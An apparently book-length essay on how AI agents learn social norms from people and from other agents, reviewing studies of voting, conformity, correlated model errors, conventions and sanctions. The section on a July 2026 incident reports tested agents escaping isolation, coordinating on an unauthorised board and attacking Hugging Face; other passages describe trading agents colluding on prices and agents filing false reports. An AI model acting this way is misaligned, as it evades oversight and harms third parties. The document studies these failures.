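Statisticians can correct for this only if they know how likely each event was to be recorded. Dividing the 50 clips by 1 and the 19 clips by 0.02 gives back the original 50 and 950. The correction can't recover events that had no chance of being saved, and it doesn't help if people behave differently because someone is watching. The residents of the apartment building may all shut the fire door when the caretaker is around, and a robot with a camera might have the same effect on them.

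### Outvoted minorities

Minority views can disappear before training starts. Suppose 30 per cent of people hold a certain view, and developers label each situation by a majority vote of randomly chosen raters. The minority view wins about 22 per cent of the time with three raters and about 8 per cent with eleven. These figures come from the formula behind Condorcet's theorem. A model trained on these labels that always gives the most likely one will never express the minority view.

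Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that averaging people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, gives minorities less than their share, even though everyone has some influence on the result. They considered two groups, each with members who all agree, and counted only the cases that the groups would decide differently. Even when everyone answered honestly, the minority won a smaller share of these cases than its share of the population, and the shortfall grew as the groups' views moved further apart.

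A little geometry shows why. Picture each group's weights as an arrow, with both arrows the same length and an angle $\theta$ between them. If the minority is a fraction $\alpha$ of the population, the average arrow lies at an angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan\varphi=\frac{\alpha\sin\theta}{1-\alpha+\alpha\cos\theta}$$

If all kinds of cases are equally common, the minority wins a fraction $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputes. The results below are for a minority of 30 per cent.

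| Angle between the groups' views | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 180° (exactly opposed) | 0% |

Dishonest answers make this worse. If people know that the car will average their weights, the majority can exaggerate its views until the average matches its real preferences. Feffer and colleagues found that the groups don't always settle on stable strategies, but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

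One alternative is to pick a person at random for each decision and follow that person's preferences. A minority of 30 per cent would win 30 per cent of disputes, and nobody would gain by lying about their preferences. However, a car governed this way would be unpredictable, and it would sometimes follow the preferences of someone with cruel views.

Defenders of majority rule can also say that minorities sometimes ought to lose every time. If 30 per cent of residents would like to keep left on the stairs, having everyone keep left 30 per cent of the time would cause collisions. This is a good reply where people need a common rule and can easily live with either one. It doesn't apply to the shunned tenant. If nine residents in ten want the robot to skip his door, under a proportional system it would deliver his parcels one day in ten, but he has a claim to them every day.

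### When people hide what they think

A view can seem to have majority support when it doesn't, as in pluralistic ignorance. In the standard example, Prentice and Miller (1993) found that Princeton students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were.

Chen, Bosse and Woensdregt (2024), in *Social norms as an interactive process*, simulated how such mistakes can arise. Their fifty agents belonged to five equally large groups that preferred different amounts of drink. Each agent saw how much others drank, guessed how much they wanted to drink, and revised its estimate of how large the five groups were. Its own drinking depended partly on its desires and partly on this perceived norm:

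$$P(\text{action})=(1-c)\times P_{\text{desire}}(\text{action})+c\times P_{\text{perceived norm}}(\text{action})$$

The number $c$ is the agent's conformity bias, which the researchers set to 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. "Simple" agents assumed that others drank exactly as they wanted. "Complex" agents correctly assumed that others were conforming too, but each also assumed that the others perceived the same norm as it did.

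At the two higher levels of conformity, the complex agents did worse, even though their theory of behaviour was closer to the truth. They came to believe that nearly everyone belonged to one group, but disagreed about which. If an agent thinks that others are mostly conforming, it learns little from their drinking about what they want, so it falls back on what it already believed. It then treats its own guess as a new observation. An agent that happens to start out leaning slightly towards "heavy drinkers" will therefore count more and more people as heavy drinkers.

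The simple agents misread many individuals but still correctly believed that the population was mixed. Chen and colleagues had started with an even mix of groups and agents that believed the mix was even, so the agents' errors tended to cancel out. Simple agents might do worse in a population where most people want the same thing and wrongly believe that others want something else.

The shunned tenant's neighbours could be such a population. Suppose only 10 per cent of them want to shun him, but they all believe that 90 per cent do. With a conformity bias of 0.8, they shun him in $0.2\times0.1+0.8\times0.9=0.74$ of encounters. A robot that assumed their behaviour matched their preferences would conclude that 74 per cent want him shunned. A robot that knew both the conformity bias and what the neighbours believed could calculate the true figure of 10 per cent. But if it estimated their belief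 at 85 per cent instead of 90, it would get 30 per cent, so an error of 5 percentage points about what they believe would produce an error of 20 points about what they want.

Asking the residents would be easier, provided that they answer honestly. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating what one wants because of social pressure. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, found that American students expressed different views on sensitive political topics when they expected their answers to become public. A robot that questioned the residents in the lobby, with neighbours listening, might get the same false impression from what they said.

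Private surveys can reveal a gap between what most people believe and what they think others believe, and sharing the results sometimes narrows it. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, privately asked married men in Saudi Arabia whether women should be free to work outside the home, and how many other men in the session would agree. Most agreed, and most underestimated how many others did. Men who learned the true figure were more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

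A machine should therefore ask people both what they think and what they believe others think, and record the answers separately. It needs the residents' own views to know what they want, and their beliefs about each other to predict what they will do. They may still punish anyone who greets the tenant until they discover that they agree with each other.

### Whether people's norms apply to machines

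The argument so far relies on the assumption that norms for people also apply to machines. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?*, tested this in two experiments with 316 participants. In the story, a runaway train will kill four miners unless someone diverts it, which will kill one other person. Participants more strongly expected a robot than a human to divert the train, and they blamed the robot more for doing nothing.

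*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) studied cases in which someone lets a language model divide money on their behalf. In the first experiment, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated how appropriate each way of dividing £10 with a stranger was, when the stranger had no say. Some read that a person had chosen the split, and others that a language model had. Participants earned a bonus for giving the most common answer, so the ratings show what they thought others would find appropriate.

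Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both humans and models. But they rated eight of the eleven possible splits, including the equal one, as less appropriate when a model chose them than when a human did. The largest difference was about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since they rated even the equal split lower for models, they may have objected partly to letting a model decide at all.

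In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged a game in which one player proposes a split and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. They considered it more appropriate for a person to reject a model's offer than a human's, but the difference was statistically significant only for offers that gave that person more than half. A fear of being cheated by machines doesn't easily explain this result. When a model rejected offers on someone's behalf, participants' ratings didn't differ significantly overall from those for a human who rejected the same offers. They seem to have been more comfortable with a model enforcing fairness than with one deciding how to share.

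Because participants were guessing each other's answers, pluralistic ignorance could affect these results too. If everyone wrongly believed that others distrust machines, the results would show a norm against machines even if few people privately supported it. People's opinions about machines can also differ from their choices. Niszczota and Antoniou cite earlier research in which people agreed that a driverless car should sacrifice its occupant to save more lives, but didn't want to own such a car.

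These findings count against Delphi more than against the voting system, because the situations in the Norm Bank mostly concern what people do, whereas the Moral Machine asked what a car should do. A developer who wants to know how a robot should behave would do well to ask people about robots' behaviour specifically.

Many human norms carry over to robots. A robot on the wrong side of the stairs gets in the way as much as a person does, and a fire door lets through just as much smoke if a robot wedged it open. Other norms depend on what people assume about whoever is acting. Residents don't mind if a neighbour glances through an open door on her way upstairs, but they may mind a great deal if a robot with a camera does the same. The robot could not learn this from a year's records of how neighbours behave.

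## Other artificial agents as the source of norms

Suppose a cleaning robot has worked in an apartment building for a year. It turns its camera away whenever it passes an open door, because residents complained when it didn't. A delivery robot that watches it could learn the same habit, and would then be following a norm that no resident has ever had to follow.

The main reason to learn from peer agents, the other artificial agents in the learner's environment, is that they share the learner's situation. For example, two robots in the same building may both have cameras and take up room in the lift, and the residents probably expect much the same of each.

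Artificial peers also face problems that people have never had. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) describe systems in which agents built on language models divide up tasks and negotiate over resources and responsibilities. Two robots might need a rule for which of them finishes a delivery round when one battery runs low, or for how to share a planning computer. Human customs such as queuing help a little, but they don't settle whether a program that has copied itself ten times should get one turn or ten.

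Engineers can settle some of these questions in advance. Bădică and colleagues describe an older approach in which agents share programmable objects with rules built in, such as a document that lets one agent lock a section while it writes. Similarly, the robots wouldn't need a convention about charging if the charging point took bookings. But the engineers have to foresee the problem and control the shared object. Otherwise the agents have to develop a rule themselves.

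### How conventions form without a designer

Researchers showed in the 1990s that very simple agents can reach a convention that nobody chose for them. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions*, studied an update rule called highest cumulative reward. Each agent adds up the payoff that each option has brought it in recent encounters. It switches when another option has a higher total than its current one.

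Suppose two robots that meet in a corridor each get 1 point if they pass and lose 1 if they collide. A robot has kept left in its last five encounters, with three passes and two collisions. Its total for left is 1 and its total for right, which it hasn't tried, is 0, so it stays on the left. After two more collisions the total for left is −1, and it switches.

If 60 per cent of the robots keep right, a robot on the left collides in 60 per cent of its encounters and loses an average of 0.2 points per encounter, while a robot on the right gains 0.2. More robots therefore switch to the right, which lowers the average score on the left further. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that in simple coordination games the probability of reaching a convention approaches 1 as the agents play longer, and that the agents keep to the convention once they reach it.

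Adam Walker and Michael Wooldridge (1995), in *Understanding the Emergence of Conventions in Multi-Agent Systems*, compared this rule with several majority rules. Under the simplest, an agent switches when it has seen more agents use another option than use its own. In some versions, agents also share what they have seen, for example with agents of the same type. A majority rule needs no information about payoffs, but the agent must be able to see what others choose.

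In both studies, researchers wrote the update rule. Language models have no such rule built in, and *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether they would form conventions anyway. Each population had 24 agents running on the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a "name" from a list of ten letters. If the names matched, both gained 100 points; otherwise, both lost 50. The instructions told each agent to maximise its own points and listed its last five interactions, but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

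Populations of all four models settled on a single name, and three of the four did so by round 15. Populations of 200 agents also agreed on a name, at a similar speed. The result meets most of Lewis's conditions for a convention, but it isn't a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, because the agents' only expectations of one another were guesses about the next move.

### Biases that appear only in groups

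Some letters won far more often than others, even though all were equally good. This partly reflected the preferences of individual agents, but it also happened with models that showed no significant preference in their first choice.

Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in a smaller game with two names, Q and M, played by Llama 3.1. On its first turn the model chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. After a success it almost always repeated the name, and after a failure it almost always switched. On the third turn, among agents that had failed twice, those that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Across the common histories, the model now chose M about 56 per cent of the time. Later agents met M more often in successful interactions, which further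 strengthened the preference for M.

A developer who tested a single agent with no history would miss this bias, so Ashery and colleagues conclude that developers should test groups as well as individuals. For a robot that learns from peers, the result also weakens the idea that a shared practice must have some merit, since it may have spread because of a quirk in how one model responds to two failures in a row.

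The researchers then added agents that always used the rival name, to see how many it took to overturn an established convention. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Among the language models it ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a population of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name the population had started with. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weaker name abandoned it with no outside pressure.

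These agents exchanged single letters with random partners, and only points were at stake. Robots with different models, regular partners and a job to do might behave differently. But if thresholds vary nearly this widely in practice, a convention among machines is not necessarily safe just because most of them follow it.

### When the machines' convention is not the human one

Two groups that solve the same coordination problem separately may settle on different conventions. For example, robots that train together in simulation may all learn to keep left on the stairs, which works among themselves but not in a building where the residents keep right.

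Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich set out this problem in 2019, in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. Self-play is training in which a program learns by interacting with copies of itself. It can produce agents that do very well with each other and badly with the group they later join. Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy was to add a small sample of the group's actual behaviour to the training. In simplified form, the learner looks for the policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) that maximises

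$$R(\pi)+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log \pi(a\mid s)$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the reward in self-play, $D$ is the sample of observed situations $s$ and actions $a$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the sample counts.

On the stairs, always keeping left and always keeping right earn the same reward in self-play, so $R$ doesn't determine which the robot should do. Ten observations of residents keeping right are enough to identify the convention. A policy that keeps right 99 per cent of the time gives these observations a total log-probability of about −0.1, compared with about −46 for one that keeps left 99 per cent of the time. The robot then learns through self-play how to follow the convention in situations that the sample doesn't cover. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this approach in simulated traffic, communication and team coordination. A little imitation made the learner much more likely to find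 the existing convention, even in a setting where ordinary self-play very rarely found it.

The remedy does not protect against bad human practices, because a robot that used it to match how the neighbours treat the shunned tenant would shun him more reliably.

Machines can also coordinate at other people's expense, as shopkeepers do when they fix prices. The scenarios in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) include tacit collusion among trading agents in an energy market. Each agent might learn that prices stay high when nobody undercuts the others, without any agent proposing a deal. A new trading agent that took its norms from its peers would learn to keep prices high too.

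### How much a crowd of copies shows

Condorcet's theorem supports trusting a majority only if its members judge independently, and robots that run on copies of one model don't. If 1,000 such delivery robots across a city all use residents' back stairs, a new robot can't rely on the theorem to conclude from their number that they are right.

A standard formula from statistics shows how much the dependence matters. Suppose that $n$ witnesses each estimate something, such as how much residents mind robots on the back stairs. Their errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two witnesses' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

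$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr)$$

The average of $k$ independent witnesses has variance $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of witnesses:

$$k=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With 1,000 robots and a correlation of 0.5, this is $1000/500.5$, or about 2. However many robots there are, the number can't exceed $1/r$.

| Correlation between errors | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
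|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The formula applies to averages of estimates, so it is only a rough guide to votes on yes-or-no questions. It also assumes the same correlation between every pair. Still, it shows that going from 100 copies to 1,000 adds almost nothing unless the correlation is very small.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one widely used set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. That figure isn't a correlation, so it can't go straight into the formula. The study also found that larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when their makers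 and designs differed, so the models developers would most like to consult may be poor checks on one another.

A robot can still reasonably copy 1,000 other robots to coordinate with them, for example by keeping right in the service tunnels. The correlation matters when the robot treats their behaviour as evidence that something is safe, permitted or welcome.

### How connections between agents spread errors

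Agents that can see each other become less independent as they interact. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with groups of seven agents that judged 448 claims from a fact-checking website. Each agent gave a verdict $y$, with 0 for true and 1 for false, and its confidence $p$ in that verdict. A formula then combined agent $i$'s verdict with those of its neighbours $N_i$, the agents whose answers it could see. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the formula is

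$$s_i=\frac{\alpha\,p_i y_i+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j\in N_i}p_j y_j}{\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\sum_{j\in N_i}p_j}$$

The agent's new verdict was "false" if $s_i$ was at least 0.5. The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the agent gives to its own view.

Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident that a claim is true, each of its neighbours is 80 per cent confident that it is false, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. With two neighbours, $s_i$ is 0.37 and the agent keeps its view. With six, $s_i$ is 0.64 and it changes its mind. The formula adds up the neighbours' confidence, so enough neighbours can outweigh the view of an agent set to rely mostly on itself.

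In the experiments, more connections made groups faster and more accurate on average. With GPT-4o and $\alpha$ at 0.75, accuracy rose from 79 per cent with two neighbours to 85 per cent with six, and the average time to agreement fell from 5.1 rounds to 3.4. A single GPT-4o scored 70 per cent on the same claims. This is evidence for learning from peers, even when those peers are copies. The agents exchanged short justifications as well as verdicts, and one copy can point out something another overlooked.

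However, densely connected groups made more of their mistakes with high confidence, especially when agents gave little weight to their own views. A newcomer who saw seven agents agree quickly and confidently would have no sign that they had all followed an early error.

The researchers imposed the formula, so some of these results reflect the formula more than the models. When they removed it and let the agents respond directly to their neighbours' messages, accuracy still rose with more connections, but only from 71 to 76 per cent.

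Han and colleagues also tested groups in which a central agent read the others' reports and decided for everyone. A central GPT-3.5 agreed with 81 per cent of the GPT-3.5 agents that reported to it but only 69 per cent of the GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were right more often. The researchers suggest that a model is more receptive to reasoning that resembles its own. Shared errors could produce the same pattern without this preference, because two copies of a model that misread a claim in the same way will agree even if neither influences the other.

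### Whether it matters who the majority is

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) found that labels alone can change how readily a model follows others. They gave 12 models questions with one correct answer, in nine tasks ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to logical deduction. Before answering, each model saw seven other participants all give the same wrong answer. They counted how often the model dropped the answer it had given alone and adopted the wrong one.

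This happened in 13.3 per cent of trials when the participants were unlabelled. The researchers then told the model which group it belonged to and labelled the participants as members of the same group or another. In one version, the groups were simply called Blue and Green.

| Labels | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Group Blue or Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
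| AI or human | 17.4% | 11.8% (not significant) |
| The model's own family or GPT | 16.4% (not significant) | 6.9% |

The significance tests compare each figure with 13.3 per cent. People show the same pattern more strongly. In a 1990 experiment that Soffer and colleagues adapted, participants conformed to an obviously wrong answer 32 per cent of the time without group labels, 58 per cent when the answer came from their own group and 8 per cent when it came from another group.

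The models responded differently from people to an ally, a participant who gives the correct answer when everyone else is wrong. In classic experiments with people, one ally nearly eliminates conformity to the wrong answer. Among the models, an ally from the same group as the wrong majority made almost no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group, an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4 per cent.

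Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of these effects and cut conformity to an unlabelled majority to 6.7 per cent. However, Soffer and colleagues cite other research in which reasoning also made models less likely to accept a correct majority answer. Labelling the participants as "safety-aligned" raised conformity to 19.6 per cent, even though their answers were still wrong.

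The questions were factual, whereas a group can set its own norms. A robot may therefore be right to favour other robots' practices in matters that concern only robots. The bias is dangerous when both groups have evidence, such as on whether a smell of smoke is serious. If seven robots ignore the smell and the residents don't, a model with this bias would give the robots more weight simply because they are robots.

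### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The tests were supposed to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research nonprofit METR, found that they had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

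In *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, Shivam gives METR's figures for how participation spread. One agent set up the main board, and more than 50 others found it within hours. Over the following days, about 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents shared their findings and split large problems into smaller assignments. One coordinator issued about 10 per cent of all assignments while the board was active, and recipients often delegated parts of their assignments to other agents. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had work traceable to that coordinator. If the sample was random, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 per cent.

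These findings are about messages and delegated work, and they don't establish that agents joined because they saw others joining. An agent might have joined because it received an assignment, wanted the shared tools, or had concluded on its own that its task was impossible.

Some of the agents' reasoning refers to the group. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent that wrote "We should obey collective", tried to delay, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually. Soffer and colleagues take the investigation as evidence of strong pressure to conform to emerging group norms. This is plausible, but obeying a group's request is different from copying what most of its members do. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse the records, and they weren't confident that they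 would have noticed if it had lied.

About 58 per cent of the agents on the board took part in the attack, so a newcomer that took its norms from the majority would have joined, whatever had drawn the others in. The 1,200 agents were also far from independent, since they came from one company, faced similar tests and read each other's messages. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, their combined judgement would have been worth about as much as that of two independent agents.

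### How machine behaviour becomes human behaviour

Once people start to follow machines, it is hard for robots to learn norms from people without also learning them from other robots.

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict a person's income bracket, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then answered again. The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases by a series of questions, and each was right 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4o wrote their explanations.

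When participants' first answers differed from those of the majority of five AIs, how often they switched depended on how united the AIs were.

| Task | All five agree | Four agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. If the five AI advisers had erred independently and the two answers had been equally likely beforehand, a unanimous answer would have been right about 98.6 per cent of the time. But the advisers for each task were decision trees trained on the same 500 cases, so their agreement was weaker evidence than independent agreement would have been. On the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only about 20 per cent of the time when all five advisers were wrong.

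These participants wanted to be accurate, and a prediction about income isn't a norm. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied cooperation itself in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*. Their 236 participants played ten rounds of a public goods game, like the one in the Karolinska experiments, in groups of three people and one program. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and each token contributed paid 0.375 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. Some participants read that the fourth player was an AI, and others read that it was a person.

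Labelling one player as an AI made no significant difference. People gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, whether or not they thought one of them was an AI. The data make an average difference of more than about four tokens unlikely, though Mutzner and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the two conditions are equivalent. The fourth player was a program in every group, so the study tests the effect of people's beliefs about the program, not how they behave with a real fourth person.

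The program's behaviour made no significant difference either. In some groups it contributed everything, in others it matched the group's previous average, and in others it contributed nothing. Participants saw only the group's total, so the other two people's contributions may have masked the program's. The study supports the idea that people apply their usual norms in mixed groups, but it doesn't show that one machine can change those norms. Mutzner and colleagues also cite research in which people cooperated less when they believed all their partners were machines, so the result may depend on humans being in the majority.

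Small influences could still add up where people meet many machines every day. Suppose that 60 per cent of a building's residents hold the lift for someone who is approaching, and the building then installs robots that never do. The robots account for a third of the lift use that residents see. Each month, the share of residents who hold the lift moves a tenth of the way towards the combined average for residents and robots. After a year, it has fallen to about 40 per cent. This rate of influence is invented, and the public goods experiment gives no reason to think that it would be this high, but any steady influence of this kind would also lower the share.

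A new robot could then study only records of the residents and correctly report that most people let the doors close, but it would have learned this partly from robots it never observed. Records from before the robots arrived would avoid this problem, but they would contain nothing about how residents want robots to behave.

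## What agents need to communicate to share norms

The delivery robot can't find out how residents want robots to behave unless somebody communicates something, even just a frown. The residents could also give a hint, state a rule or point to a list the house committee has published. A channel that conveys more lets a newcomer tell apart more of the building's four regularities.

### What silence leaves open

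The robot can detect the shunning and a shared rule on the stairs just by watching. If it knows that people get tired by ten, it can also rule out the coffee break as a norm. But it can't tell by watching whether the rule on the stairs is a convention, and it learns almost nothing about the fire door rule.

*Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2022) describes a child's first visit to a restaurant, where another child throws peanut shells on the floor. The first child looks around for someone to object, and nobody does. She now has reason to doubt that the restaurant forbids it, but she doesn't know whether customers must or merely may throw shells on the floor. She had to observe the other customers' reactions as well as the act to learn even this much.

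### What a learner must work out from a sanction

Sanctions show whether others approve of a behaviour, which the behaviour alone does not. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute defines normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions. Working out which behaviour a sanction was for is usually the hardest of these steps.

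Suppose a resident snaps at the robot in the lobby. In the previous minute, the robot hummed, blocked the letterboxes, pointed its camera at an open door and did five other things, and each of the eight is equally likely to have annoyed her. To find the cause, the robot deliberately repeats four of them on its next trip, at the risk of annoying her again. If she objects to every offence, the robot can rule out four of the eight whether she reacts or stays silent, and it can identify the cause in three such trips. If she objects only half the time, her silence lowers the probability that the cause is among the four it repeated only from 50 to 33 per cent.

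The learner must then decide whether the sanction reflects a norm or a personal grievance. The essay uses legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and political scientist Barry Weingast's theory, which separates third-party punishment from retaliation. People who retaliate act on their own sense of being wronged, while third parties punish what their group classes as punishable. A resident whose foot the robot has run over would complain whatever the building's norms were, so an objection from an unharmed bystander is better evidence of a norm.

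It also matters who is entitled to object when someone breaks a norm. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "metanorms" for expectations about who will enforce a norm and how. For example, a robot might know that residents dislike loud music after ten without knowing that they want the caretaker, rather than a robot, to knock on the door.

Sanctions can show a learner that shunning the tenant is a norm, while the coffee break is only a habit. Nobody minds if a resident skips coffee, but the neighbours frown at a resident who greets the tenant. On the stairs, a grumble at someone on the left confirms that people want a common side. Sanctions help less at the fire door, since residents who prop it open themselves are badly placed to scold others for it, and a robot that mistook their silence for consent would conclude that the building allows it. A learner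 also sees no sanctions where nobody breaks the rule. Even in NormGym, where every violation drew a visible penalty, models learned mostly from the penalties they received themselves.

### Sanctions that agents abuse

A learner that relies on sanctions also needs the people or machines imposing them to be honest. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested what happens when some of them aren't. They ran three simulated competitions in which language-model agents marketed products on social media, competed as rival chatbots, or fished in a shared lake. The instructions stated the norms, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and each agent could report others for breaking them. Under the simplest mechanism, any report removed its target from the competition.

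Half of the agents were "bad". In one version, the researchers had trained them on harmful advice and insecure computer code, unrelated to the competitions. These agents broke the norms more often than the good ones. In the marketing and chatbot competitions, they also reported rivals who had done nothing wrong, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. An observer could therefore learn almost nothing from a removal in those two settings, because it was about as likely to follow good behaviour as bad.

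At the lake, the same kind of agent reported mostly real offences. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by self-interest. A marketer gains from the removal of any competitor, but a fishing agent gains most from the removal of agents that overfish. Agents that the researchers told to win at all costs filed many false reports at the lake too.

The researchers then tried several remedies. Having a small language model check each report helped in all twelve combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing anyone whose report failed the check worked very well in some settings, but it also removed honest agents who had made a mistake. A more dependable mechanism kept a reliability score for each reporter. If an agent has filed $v$ valid and $f$ false reports, its score is

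$$\rho=\frac{2+v}{3+v+k\,(1+2+\dots+f)}$$

The number $k$ sets how heavily false reports count, and each false report counts more than the one before. A newcomer starts with a score of 2/3. With $k=3$, an agent with ten valid reports and one false one scores 0.75, so an honest mistake does little harm. An agent with ten of each scores about 0.07. The mechanism adds up the scores of everyone who reports the same target and checks the target only when the total reaches 2/3, so it would take ten agents with that score to trigger a check.

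This mechanism came first or second in eleven of the twelve combinations. On a scale where removing agents at random scores 1, it scored 2.39 in the chatbot competition with the badly trained agents, compared with 1.10 for the simplest mechanism and 0.72 for removing false reporters.

A robot could keep similar scores for residents who complain about other people's behaviour. But Ye and Steinhardt's mechanism needs a checker that already knows the norms, and a newly arrived robot doesn't know them. It can only compare each resident's objections with those of the others, which fails if most residents are dishonest.

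### Hints and statements

Residents can also warn the robot before they punish it. *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch* (Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of communication. A sanction rewards or punishes an observed act. A tell is an explicit message of approval or disapproval, such as a warning about what will happen next time. A hint, such as coldness, expresses someone's attitude indirectly, so the receiver has to infer what it means.

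Their simulation had 100 simple learning agents, 30 of them infected with a disease at the start, who moved between home, a park, a café and a clinic. The norm was that infected agents should stay out of public places, and the sanction was forced quarantine. Agents treated tells and hints as possible sanctions, giving a tell 50 per cent of the weight of a real sanction and a hint 30 per cent. They could also learn from what others in the same place received. The figures below are percentages, averaged over 20 runs.

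| What agents received | Healthy | Dead | Infected agents who stayed home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46 | 41 | 61 |
| Sanctions | 78 | 20 | 96 |
| Sanctions and tells | 76 | 21 | 95 |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 67 | 29 | 95 |
| Sanctions and hints | 98 | 2 | 99 |

Hints may have done better than tells in Tzeng and colleagues' simulation because they had two effects. The total number of messages was kept equal, but a hint brought an immediate feeling of guilt or pleasure as well as a forecast of punishment, while a tell brought only the forecast. Expressed emotions brought only the immediate feeling, and did worse than sanctions alone. No society combined tells with guilt, so the study can't show that hints are better than plain speech. It also didn't test the main weakness of hints, which is that they can be misread, because every agent was honest and could interpret what it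 received. A robot that gets a cold stare in the lobby has to guess whether it did something wrong or the resident slept badly.

An agent can learn from explicit statements that a fire door should stay shut, even if people often prop it open. Olson and Forbus built a program that reads sentences and stores how common an act is separately from how people judge it. It would store "people often prop the door open" as information about how common the act is, and "you should keep it shut" as a judgment. The program can therefore represent a rule that people often break, although such a rule doesn't count as a norm under the definition by Malle and colleagues.

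Statements can also cover situations that never arise. The robot can ask a resident whether she would still keep right if everyone else kept left, or still shun the tenant if everyone else stopped. She may be wrong about herself, but her answers are direct evidence of whether she is following a convention, a social norm or what she takes to be a moral norm, which the robot could not determine just by watching her.

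### Agents that listen and agents that copy

In the EMIL project, Rosaria Conte, Giulia Andrighetto and colleagues distinguished hearing about a duty from seeing a habit. *Emergence In the Loop*, by Andrighetto, Conte and colleagues, describes how norms emerge from interactions between agents and then "immerge" into the agents' minds, changing what the agents do next.

The project's simulations used two kinds of agent. A social conformer does whatever it sees others do most often. A norm recogniser has a module for identifying norms. It can use messages about what is obligatory to form a normative belief, which is a belief that some act is required.

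Cecconi and Conte (2009), in *Normal = Normative?*, studied what happens when a barrier suddenly stops agents from moving between social settings. Populations of recognisers formed new normative beliefs and generated new norms, whatever the most frequent act had been. Conformers can only spread a practice that is already common, because they have no normative beliefs and so cannot come to believe that a rare act is required. At the fire door, a population of conformers would go on wedging it open. A recogniser that heard enough people insist on shutting it could come to believe in the rule even if the door was still open.

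*Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) placed language-model agents with conflicting preferences in a simulated town, where they communicated in ordinary language. A few were "norm entrepreneurs", who began with personal norms such as "no smoking indoors" and tried to persuade others. The rest picked up possible norms from conversations and from their own thoughts about what they saw. Each agent stored a norm as a sentence, with its type (descriptive or injunctive) and an importance score from 1 to 100.

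Before adopting a norm, an agent checked whether it matched the conversation or thought it came from, whether it was new, whether its type was right, and whether it conflicted with norms the agent already held. In every run, all the agents came to accept and follow some common norms, and conflicts almost disappeared. One agent, a habitual smoker, stopped smoking indoors and later reminded another agent of the rule. Descriptive norms were harder to establish than injunctive ones, perhaps because an agent can learn a rule from one sentence but has to see a custom repeatedly to recognize it.

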